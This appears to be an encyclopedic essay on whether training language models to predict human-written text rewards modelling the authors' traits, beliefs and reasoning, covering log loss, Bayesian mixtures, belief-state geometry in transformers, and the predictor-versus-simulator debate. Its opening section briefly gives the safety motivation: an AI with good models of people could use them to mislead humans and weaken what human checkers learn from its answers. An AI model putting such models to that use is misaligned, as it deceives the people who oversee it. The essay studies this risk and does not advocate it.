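# Whether training AI to predict human-produced data rewards modelling the humans who produced it

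## What it means for training to reward a model of the author

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict text. Developers show a neural network a huge body of books, news, code and forum posts, and adjust it to give higher probability to whatever comes next. People wrote most of that text. What someone writes next depends on who they are, what they believe and what they want, so a predictor that picked up on these traits could make better guesses than one that tracked only grammar and subject matter. How far predictive training rewards this is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

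Safety researchers ask whether training rewards modelling people because a system with a good model of people has much of what it would need to mislead them. A second reason, which Kumar and Garrabrant gave in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), is that a human checker learns less from a good-looking answer when the system that produced it models human judgement. If the reward for modelling people comes from the data, training on something other than human writing might avoid both problems.

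### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of "The Earth revolves around the", after which an effective model puts high probability on "sun" and very little on unrelated words. A network trained only to make these predictions is called a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

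To score the predictions, developers use log loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Only the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next enters the sum. If that probability was 1/2, the token costs 1 bit; at 1/8 it costs 3 bits. A four-token text whose tokens had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 costs 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are expensive.

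The bits correspond to actual file size. Arithmetic coding turns any such model into a program that compresses files, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) states that the compressed text is on average at most 2 bits longer than the model's total log loss on it. Training a language model therefore amounts to training a compressor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) had already pointed out. The reward for working out something about an author is the number of bits it removes from the compressed file.

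There is a floor. Write $D$ for the true distribution of texts and $D_M$ for the distribution that the model assigns. The expected loss on a whole text then splits in two:

$$H(D, D_M) = H(D) + KL(D \,\|\, D_M).$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Learning to infer the author from the text can shrink the second term but not the first.

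During training, the model always predicts from the real preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses, which is usually called teacher forcing (*The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, 2024). Every clue about the author in that text therefore comes from its real source. When a finished model generates text, its own output becomes part of the context. As a result, Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models*, no particular speaker is fixed at the start, and information about one accumulates as the model picks each token.

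### Incentive as a property of the loss

A feature, meaning a piece of information or a computation inside the network, has a training incentive when having it would lower the loss. The term doesn't imply that the network wants anything. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss on a sample of text. It favours features that lower the loss, provided that the network can represent them and reach them through a series of small improvements.

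How much training rewards a feature depends on how often the feature improves predictions and by how much. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a word such as "colour", which British and American writers spell differently, and that half the writers are British. A model with no information about the writer's country gives each spelling a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that uses the word "lorry" from two paragraphs earlier might give the British spelling a probability of 0.9. If predictions like this are right nine times in ten, the average loss on such words falls to about 0.47 bits. The saving is 0.53 bits per word, or roughly 0.0005 bits per token across the whole text. The incentive to learn the feature is real but tiny, and thousands of other features compete for the same capacity in the network.

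Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory around this competition. They supposed that prediction breaks up into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. If piece $k$ affects a fraction $p_k$ of predictions and lowers the loss on those from $b_k$ to $a_k$, learning it lowers the average loss by $p_k(b_k - a_k)$, the same calculation as in the spelling example. Two limits determine where learning stops. If each piece takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them. Each piece also needs a minimum number of examples in the data, so the network never learns a skill that is too rare. It follows, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, that going over the same corpus again does not create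 new rare skills. On this account, a network should learn a good deal about common kinds of writer and almost nothing specific to a writer who left only three letters.

The theory fitted an artificial dataset of 500 separate subtasks well. It fitted real language models less closely, because the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that several skills contribute to a single prediction. Later work supports the general idea that models learn skills in an order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models from four families through training on 91 simple tasks and found that they learned the tasks in much the same order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. The agreement held only when the researchers counted a task as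 learned at a fixed accuracy, and the tasks covered things like word forms, translation and logic, so we can only guess where inferring an author would fall in the order.

The incentive to learn a feature also depends on what the network has already learned. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses small two-layer networks that start with weights close to zero. The loss in these networks falls in steps separated by plateaus, and which inactive neuron activates next depends on how well its output correlates with the remaining error. Two-layer networks with a squared-error loss differ greatly from language models, but the logic seems likely to carry over. If topic and vocabulary already account for most of what an author's profession would predict, a separate representation of the profession would reduce the loss only slightly. The room for improvement also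 varies between tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that models predicted a large share of tokens almost perfectly and that most of the average loss came from hard tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, so an author model has to improve predictions there.

### How deep a model of a person can go

Kumar and Garrabrant used "human model" broadly, for anything from a predictor of which outcomes people will approve of to an imitation of human thinking. An author model is narrower. It is information inside a predictor about the person who produced a text, which the predictor uses to predict what that person writes next. Human models in the broad sense and author models can both be shallow or deep.

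*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the multiplication problem 347 × 28 to show that prediction can require an algorithm. A twelve-year-old might post an attempt at it on a homework forum, in lower case and without full stops.

The shallowest thing a predictor can learn from a text is its style. If the text has had no capitals so far, the predictor predicts that none will follow. This requires no model of a person, because a running count of capitals and punctuation is enough.

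A predictor can also model the author's attributes, such as age, nationality, schooling or skill. These are latent variables, meaning facts that shaped the text but aren't stated in it. A predictor that infers the poster attends a British primary school will assign more probability to "maths" than to "math", and more to "my teacher" than to "my professor".

The author's beliefs and aims are at a deeper level. The child wants a number to copy down before tomorrow morning, and will probably thank whoever supplies it and ignore whoever explains the method. For this level, Andreas borrowed a standard scheme from philosophy in which people hold beliefs and desires, form an intention based on them, and then produce an utterance, which is the only part the training data contain. Moods belong at this level too, because they affect how people write. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) note in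 *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer and a satisfied one phrase things differently.

Deeper again is reproducing the steps of someone's reasoning. The child has got as far as 347 × 20 = 6,940 and now needs 347 × 8. The right answer is 2,776. A child who forgets to add the carried 5 will write 2,726. A feature that does arithmetic raises the probability of 2,776, and knowing the poster's age spreads some probability over wrong answers in general, but to single out 2,726 a predictor has to follow the procedure that the child is following, slip included. (It could also have memorised the error, which is one reason this level is hard to test.)

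The fullest model of an author would simulate their whole mind, including whatever never reaches the page. Some well-known descriptions of base models sound like this. The writer Janus called them simulators, but the *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work* explains this as simulating the behaviour of the process that produced the next word, and adds that a model usually has too little information to settle on one true process. Log loss scores only the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't reward an internal resemblance to the author that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

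Evidence that a network models an author at one depth is weak evidence that it models the author at the next. For example, a network that encodes an author's age may not represent any of the author's beliefs. Andreas argued that language models are models of agents "in a narrow sense", with approximate and partial representations, and denied that this made them human-like in general.

### Author, narrator, character and reader

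The person whom a predictor models may not be the author. Take the opening of an imaginary short story:

> I had learned the bottom row of letters from the man ahead of me. I told the optician I could read it, and she ticked the box and wished me luck with the lorries.

The author is whoever wrote this passage, perhaps a novelist with perfect eyesight who has driven only small cars. The narrator is the driver who says "I". The optician is a character with a false belief. The reader is the person the author has in mind, who shares that belief until the third sentence because the author withheld the fact until then.

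Each of them affects different later words. What the optician says next follows from her mistake, and what the driver says to his new employer follows from his secret. The author determines the spelling of "tyre" and how likely the driver is to hit something by the last page. How much the story explains about licensing rules depends on the reader. In a product review or a forum post, the author and the narrator are normally the same person, so the distinction hardly matters. But in fiction, a predictor could represent every character in detail and still contain little information about the novelist.

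Whether a mistake is the character's or the author's affects what text is likely to follow. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, may believe the claim, or may be using the digits for some other purpose, such as a hidden message. Someone may correct the character's mistake on the next page, whereas the narrator is likely to repeat a mistake that the author believes.

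Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of two speakers in a dialogue, varying each speaker's emotion independently. They found one set of internal representations for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other party's. The model used the same two sets whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or two characters with generic names. At least for emotions, then, the model seems to track roles in the conversation more than fixed individuals, and the researchers did not find a representation of one character's mood that stayed active throughout the dialogue.

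The data-generating process includes the author and often also an editor, a website's template, and the events the text reports. Andreas conceded that real corpora contain automated text and text written with no particular intention. A model can predict a cookie notice, for example, without modelling anyone's mind.

### Three questions that can be tested

Training rewards a model of the author if having one lowers the predictor's loss. Researchers can test this by giving a predictor information about the writer and measuring how many bits its loss falls, or they can reason from the fact that a corpus mixes the work of many authors. A positive answer shows only that the incentive exists. Training may still not produce an author model, because the gain may be too small or the model too hard to find.

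Andreas tested in a toy world whether trained models have author models. He generated 10,000 short encyclopedia articles from three types of author: one believed a set of propositions A, one believed a different set B, and one believed everything in both. He trained a small network of an older design on the articles without labelling them by author. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, could identify a new article's author type with 98% accuracy from the activations at the fifth token, so the information was present. To show that the network also used it, Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, and the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The toy world was about as favourable a test as possible, because the author's type was the main hidden fact to learn. But Sofroniew and colleagues later found representations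 of emotions in a commercial model that they could also read out, and strengthening or weakening these representations changed the model's output.

The formula for log loss does not refer to people, and *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applies the same formula to sound recordings. Any reward for modelling humans must therefore come from the data. Kumar and Garrabrant accordingly expected an AI that grew up in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They did not expect such a world to be free of information about humans, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it.

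## Why inferring the author improves prediction

A training corpus mixes the work of many people who write differently. The rules of probability therefore imply that the best possible predictor of the corpus makes predictions that depend on clues about the author. This result determines the predictor's outputs but not how it computes them.

### The mixture formula

Sort the people who wrote a corpus into types, and let $z$ be the type of whoever wrote the text at hand. Types can be coarse, such as British and American, or so fine that each person is a type of their own. Because the text doesn't state $z$, the probability of the next token is an average over the types:

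$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, z).$$

Here $p(z \mid x_{1:t})$ is the probability, given the text so far, that an author of type $z$ wrote it, and $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, z)$ is the probability that such an author would continue with this token. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two steps "infer latent" and "condition on the latent". When the next token arrives, Bayes' rule revises the weights:

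$$p(z \mid x_{1:t+1}) \propto p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, z).$$

Each new token shifts weight toward the types of author that had given it a high probability. Statisticians call such a distribution over hidden possibilities a belief, a term that doesn't imply a mind.

A predictor minimizes expected log loss only when its probabilities equal the true ones, which follow this formula. The best predictor therefore behaves as if it held a belief about the author and updated it after every token, though it need not contain anything that looks like a belief.

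The formula also holds when $z$ is something irrelevant, such as the weekday on which the author was born. Whether the author's type is worth inferring depends on how much it would improve predictions. Suppose that one ideal predictor has only the text, while another also has a label that gives the author's type. The label lowers the expected loss on the next token by

$$I(x_{t+1}; z \mid x_{1:t}) = H(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) - H(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, z).$$

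This is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the author's type, given the text. It measures how much learning the author's type would still improve prediction. It is zero if every type of author would continue the text in the same way, or if the text already reveals the type. A small value can therefore mean either that the author's type is irrelevant or that a good predictor has already inferred it.

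Over a whole text, these savings add up to the information that the text carries about its author. That can't exceed $H(z)$, the uncertainty about the author before the first word. With a million equally common authors, $H(z)$ is about 20 bits. Knowing the author's name would therefore save an ideal predictor at most 20 bits on a 100,000-token novel, or 0.0002 bits per token. Inferring the author from the text has no such limit, because it improves prediction again on every token that depends on the author. Trained models fall short of the ideal, so the name may help them more than this.

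### Two types of author

Suppose a corpus consists of questionnaires, each containing one person's yes-or-no answers. Half the people are yes-sayers, who answer "yes" to any question with probability 0.9, and the other half are no-sayers, who do so with probability 0.1. Once we know a person's type, knowing their earlier answers doesn't improve our prediction of the next one.

Half the answers in the corpus are "yes" and half are "no", so a predictor that doesn't use authorship assigns each a probability of 1/2, and its loss stays at 1 bit per answer. Conditioning on the respondent's type, which predicts the answer correctly 90% of the time, reduces the average loss to $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits.

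A predictor that infers the type also has a loss of 1 bit on the first answer. Suppose that this answer is "yes". By Bayes' rule the respondent is now a yes-sayer with probability 0.9, so the mixture formula gives another "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss on the second answer is 0.680 bits, and by symmetry it is the same after a "no". If the first two answers agree, which has probability 0.82, the likelier type has probability 0.988 and the expected loss on the third answer is 0.499 bits. If they disagree, which has probability 0.18, the evidence cancels out and the expected loss goes back up to 1 bit. The expected loss on the third answer, averaged over both cases, is 0.589 bits.

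| Answer | Ignoring the author | Inferring the type | Knowing the type | Saving still available from a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.680 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 0.589 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.120 bits |
| 4 | 1 bit | 0.529 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.060 bits |

Over 100 answers, a predictor that ignores the author has a total loss of 100 bits, and one that is given the author's type has a loss of 46.9 bits. A predictor that has to infer the type has a loss of at most 47.9 bits, because the uncertainty about the type is only 1 bit. It can therefore get nearly all the benefit of being given the type.

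With more types, the inference takes longer. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, solved the same problem for coins, where each training sequence records flips of one coin with its own bias. If the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after $\ell$ flips a label would still save about $0.72/\ell$ bits on the next flip. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from different numbers of coins. The loss at each position was close to the calculated value.

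Inferring the author lowers the average loss, but it can raise the loss on a particular author. In the setting with evenly spread biases, if someone says "yes" half the time, the ideal predictor's expected loss is 1 bit on the first answer and 1.085 bits on the second, because the first answer, whether yes or no, looks like evidence of a bias. Riechers and colleagues also saw this early rise in loss in their trained networks.

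The mixture formula also applies to conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) let $z$ stand for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. A model that matches the distribution of human speech should give human replies and its own replies about the same probability per token. The base models came close to this. The post-trained models gave their own replies a much higher probability than human ones, which fits the view that post-training replaces the mixture of speakers with a single speaker. However, the test is weak evidence of inference. In the questionnaire example, a predictor that always gave 50/50 odds would pass, because it would score 1 bit per answer on both human data and its own.

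### A running tally does the same job

A predictor can reach the ideal loss on the questionnaires without representing types of people. Let $d$ be the number of "yes" answers so far minus the number of "no" answers. By Bayes' rule, the respondent is a yes-sayer with probability $1/(1 + 9^{-d})$, and the probability that the next answer is "yes" is

$$0.1 + \frac{0.8}{1 + 9^{-d}}.$$

A network could store $d$, adding 1 for each "yes" and subtracting 1 for each "no", and use this fixed curve to turn it into a prediction. Its loss would equal that of a network with an explicit belief. If the respondents' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best predictor is even simpler, giving "yes" a probability of $(k+1)/(\ell+2)$ after $k$ "yes" answers out of $\ell$. Laplace solved this problem in 1774 (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026, *the geometry of nonergodic composition*).

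In the two-type example, the tally and the belief carry the same information, since each determines the other. A probe that reads the respondent's type from a network's activations would work equally well on both designs. So a network that only counts can still contain information about the author's type.

A predictor may still learn something more general than separate tallies. Suppose that yes-sayers also write longer comments, use more exclamation marks and sign off with "cheers". A predictor with one shared variable for the type needs one link from that variable to each habit, whereas a predictor that connects the habits directly needs a link for every pair, which is far more when there are dozens of habits. If capacity is scarce, training should tend to produce the shared variable, although it could still be a weighted count of many habits.

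Counts are enough in these examples only because the order of the answers carries no information. Ray and colleagues stress that this is unusual, because most real sources have some structure in the order of their tokens. A respondent who alternates strictly between "yes" and "no" and one who answers at random both say "yes" half the time, so a count of "yes" answers can't distinguish them, even though the first is perfectly predictable. In general, a predictor has to retain everything in the past that helps predict the future, which can be far more than a few totals.

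### Andreas's model of writers and their texts

Andreas applied this reasoning to human writing. Write $B$ and $D$ for the beliefs and desires of an author drawn from a population, $I$ for the intention they lead to and $U$ for the resulting utterance. On his belief-desire-intention scheme, a language model then learns

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B, D)\, p(I \mid B, D)\, p(U \mid I),$$

which is a mixture over mental states that it never observes.

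His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and basic knowledge of the world are enough to produce this prefix and guess the next word. But if that word is "sentient", a plausible continuation has to draw on what else a person with this belief would think. Few if any training texts defend the sentience of rutabagas, so the predictor has to infer this from how other authors' beliefs relate to one another.

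Andreas claimed that the language models of 2022, when predicting the next word, sometimes inferred partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, or of people the text mentions. Andreas also claimed that these representations influenced the models' predictions, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

He used the toy encyclopedia, with its three types of author, to demonstrate both claims. Each article listed ten propositions that a single author believed, so articles could contradict each other, but an article by an A-type author contained only A-type beliefs. The trained network reproduced this pattern. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only the third type, O, who believed both sets of propositions, which is close to the equal thirds in the data.

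The mixture formula also gives a benchmark for the 98% accuracy of his probe. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, then an opening proposition from set A rules out a B-type author. It leaves a 2/3 probability of an A-type author and 1/3 of an O-type author, because O-type authors pick from A only half the time. After five propositions from A, the probability of an A-type author is 32/33. An ideal reader would then misjudge only the O-type authors who picked all five propositions from the same set. These wrote about 2% of the articles, so the ideal reader would also be about 98% accurate. On these assumptions, the network's activations contained practically all the information in the text about its author.

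Steering the network towards an A-type author worked less completely, and the 11% of its output that wasn't A-type was O-type.

For real language models, Andreas relied on narrower findings, including a single neuron that tracked whether a product review was favourable. He also described 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues, in which probes recovered facts about objects in stories and laboratory protocols with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. These representations concern the situation a text describes, which authors and readers usually agree about, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of whether a model represents a belief as belonging to a particular author.

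### Belief states inside trained networks

The questionnaires have a hidden fact that stays the same throughout a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied data in which the hidden fact keeps changing, and looked inside trained networks for the matching beliefs. The data came from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. Each state has a most likely token, which the process emits 85% of the time when it ends a step in that state.

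An observer who knows these rules but can't see the state holds a belief made up of three probabilities, which start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After the sequence AB it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), but after BA it is about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Both sequences contain one A and one B, so counting tokens isn't enough to determine the belief.

Since the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts that this particular fractal should be found inside the network.

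Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, showing it only tokens. For each input, they recorded the transformer's final residual stream, the running list of 64 numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, and fitted a linear map from these numbers to the three probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method wasn't creating the pattern.

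The researchers also tested whether the network represents more of the belief than it needs to output the next-token probabilities. They used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about this process, and many of them imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). In this case, the researchers found the beliefs only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

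The finding is relevant to authors because clues about them often become useful only later in the text. The word "lorry" suggests a British author, which may do little to help predict the next word, but a predictor that discards this clue can't use it two paragraphs later to predict the spelling "colour".

Bayes' rule updates such beliefs one token at a time, whereas attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to bring in information from earlier tokens, handles those tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes these beliefs. They found that, at least in this small network, attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token, with less weight on tokens further back. The sum is a distorted version of the correct belief,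 and the next stage of the network corrects the distortion.

Shai and colleagues suggested that the users represented in training data act like separate sources, each with its own hidden states. A model would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in. Ray and colleagues built a minimal version using two Mess3 processes with different settings instead of human authors. Each training sequence came entirely from one process. Both processes used the same three tokens, so no single token identified the source. After training, a linear map from the activations recovered the correct six-part belief on new sequences with an $R^2$ of about 0.985. As evidence built up against one source, its part of the representation shrank towards zero, as expected from the theory. An untrained network already reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so a moderately good fit can arise without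 any learning.

An author has many traits, and a joint belief over every combination of them would be enormous. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five hidden, independent processes. A joint belief would take 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take only 10. The networks used about 10, even when they had room for the joint belief. When the processes depended on each other, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions slowly. By analogy, a language model might represent an author's age and politics separately and take a long time to learn how they are related.

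All of these sequences are artificial. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to ordinary language by having a language model write 400,000 documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens. Each token gave only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the direction, but a smaller transformer trained only on this text still partly tracked it. A linear read-out identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model.

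Jerpelea also trained a comparison network on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving between neighbours. This network did almost as well on the original documents, scoring 52%. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction from recent tokens, and knowing how the direction moves added little. This is encouraging for author inference, which mainly requires accumulating evidence about something that stays fixed.

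There is less evidence from large pretrained models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces in a language model's activations that encode the mean and spread the model infers for a distribution. Moving the activations along these surfaces changed the model's estimates with fewer side effects than moving them in a straight line. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves open whether similar structures exist for the abstract hidden variables of natural language. It also warns that a triangle-like shape can appear when several features divide up a range of contexts without encoding any uncertainty. We therefore shouldn't assume that a commercial model stores a neat probability for each type of author.

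### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The same mathematics may explain in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assumed that a hidden concept shapes the whole of each training document. Wikipedia biographies, for example, often move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Predicting such documents well requires inferring the concept. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then break off after "Marie Curie was". The model can infer from the first two examples that a nationality comes next. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish".

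No biography jumps from one person to another like this, so the prompt is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence for that concept than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel out. The weight it gives each wrong concept then shrinks exponentially. In the questionnaire example, which has no such joins, each answer gives 2.5 bits of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the true type by almost six.

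In experiments on artificial data, both transformers and an older type of network learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training documents. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. Two models can therefore predict equally well on average but differ in how well they infer a hidden variable from an unusual prompt.

A concept in this sense is closer to a document's format than to its author. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) instead uses the writer's intention as the hidden variable. If one message leaves a probability $\varepsilon_1$ that the reader infers the wrong intention, and an independent message with the same intention leaves $\varepsilon_2$, Jiang puts the ambiguity of the two together at $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. In the questionnaires, one "yes"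 leaves a 10% chance of the wrong type and two leave 1.2%, close to the 1% this rule gives.

Riechers and colleagues argued that in-context learning follows from successful next-token prediction in any type of network. Their proof covers only text that resembles the training data, so it doesn't show what a model will infer about an author unlike any in that data.

### What the argument assumes

Inferring the author improves prediction only if authors differ in ways that affect their text. If half of authors answered "yes" to a question 55% of the time and the other half 45%, even knowing for certain which group an author belonged to would save only 0.007 bits per answer. Inferring the author probably helps about as little in technical manuals or legal boilerplate, where house style and subject matter determine most of the wording.

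Inferring the author also helps only if the author stays the same for long enough. Suppose that after each answer there is an even chance that a random new person takes over the questionnaire. The loss on the second answer then rises from 0.680 bits to 0.925, because the first answer may have come from someone else. If a new person took over every time, earlier answers would not help predict later ones. Forum threads and jointly edited articles also change authors partway through, and a predictor does better on them by tracking who is writing than by assuming a single author.

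A label helps prediction most before the first token, when there is no text to infer anything from. How quickly the text makes up for a missing label depends on the kind of clue. Riechers and colleagues give the example of a corpus split between stories with a Mr. Dursley and stories with a Mr. Wonka, where the first surname shows which kind of story it is. Authors who use the same words at slightly different rates take much longer to tell apart. Riechers and colleagues also sketch a hierarchy for written text in which the author comes after language and genre, which suggests that many short texts end before the author is clear.

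Finally, the network needs enough capacity, and training has to find the right variable. Shai and colleagues inferred in 2024 that a model with the lowest possible loss needs a residual stream with at least as many dimensions as there are states in the smallest process that could generate the data. For natural language, that number would exceed the size of any residual stream, so a language model can keep only a compressed version of the ideal belief. Andreas warned that training might not find the variable at all, because systems that try to discover hidden structure, such as a language's grammar, from unlabelled data often settle on the wrong structure. Since a few dozen labelled examples had greatly improved grammar learners, he suggested annotating a small number of training documents with their authors' beliefs and goals.

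## Whether good prediction requires thinking like a human

The mixture formula determines an ideal predictor's probabilities, but many computations could produce them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses exactly like an adult because a huge team has written down an answer to everything a questioner might say. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that most philosophers deny such a machine would be intelligent. They argue that language models do more than look up answers, because they can blend patterns from their training data into new text. Many designs are still possible between a lookup table and a copy of a human mind.

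### Predictors and simulators

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", Janus compared a trained predictor to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how a person moves while planning a holiday, but only the person wants the holiday. Janus argued that a language model is similarly a rule for how text continues, and that beliefs and goals belong to the characters in the text, which the essay calls simulacra. The same network can write characters with opposing beliefs and goals, such as the two sides of a quarrel.

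Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, rejected the word "simulator" along with "imitator". A comment on the post replied that "predictor" and "simulator" are compatible descriptions, using a distinction it credited to the writer Cleo Nardo. The language model alone is a predictor, because it takes a text and outputs probabilities for the next token. A simulation arises when another program repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

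This settles most of the dispute about words, but not what happens inside the network during a single prediction. A model continuing an angry customer's letter might reason somewhat as the customer would, or it might have learned what angry customers tend to write. Janus's picture allows both. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a later account of AI assistants, also starts from the idea that predictors learn to simulate characters.

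### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and often harder. He was answering the common assumption that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The person who made the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to know that 89 is likely to come next. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but factoring the product is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. There are about $10^{297}$ primes of that length. If the person chose among them at random, a predictor that can't factor the product has a loss of about 987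 bits on the first prime. One that can factor it has a loss of about 1 bit, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first.

Yudkowsky's second example is a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash function turns a text into a short code, called a hash, and is designed to be impractical to reverse. Making such a list is easy, but predicting the texts from the hashes requires breaking the function.

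Predicting even ordinary documents can require knowledge that their writers lacked before the events described. The scientists who wrote a results section had to run the experiment to get the numbers, but a predictor has to guess them from the methods section. Similarly, a journalist can report yesterday's events without having been able to foresee them.

His other examples concern the people who write the text. They may spend hours revising what a model has to predict one token at a time, with a limited number of computing steps per token. Yudkowsky guessed about 200 for GPT-4. He also pointed out that predicting which mistake someone will make takes more than being prone to it. An actress who knew you well enough could reproduce your errors on stage without being as error-prone as you. In his most extreme example, a person asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo",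 and a hypothetical mind gives "mongo" a probability of 20% in advance. Predicting the word that well would require extraordinary knowledge of the speaker, even though saying it takes no effort.

Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPTs are trained on is different from being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking like humans.

The primes, hashes and results sections show that log loss rewards abilities in mathematics, code-breaking and science that the author lacks. A predictor could have all of these abilities without any knowledge of people. A better model of the author lowers the loss only in the cases of revision, error and invented words. Large gains on rare text also have little effect on what a network learns. If one token in a trillion were the first prime in such a list, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about a billionth of a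 bit per token. Gradient descent would also need a series of small improvements leading to a factoring method, and there may be no such series.

### What a hard task shows about the network

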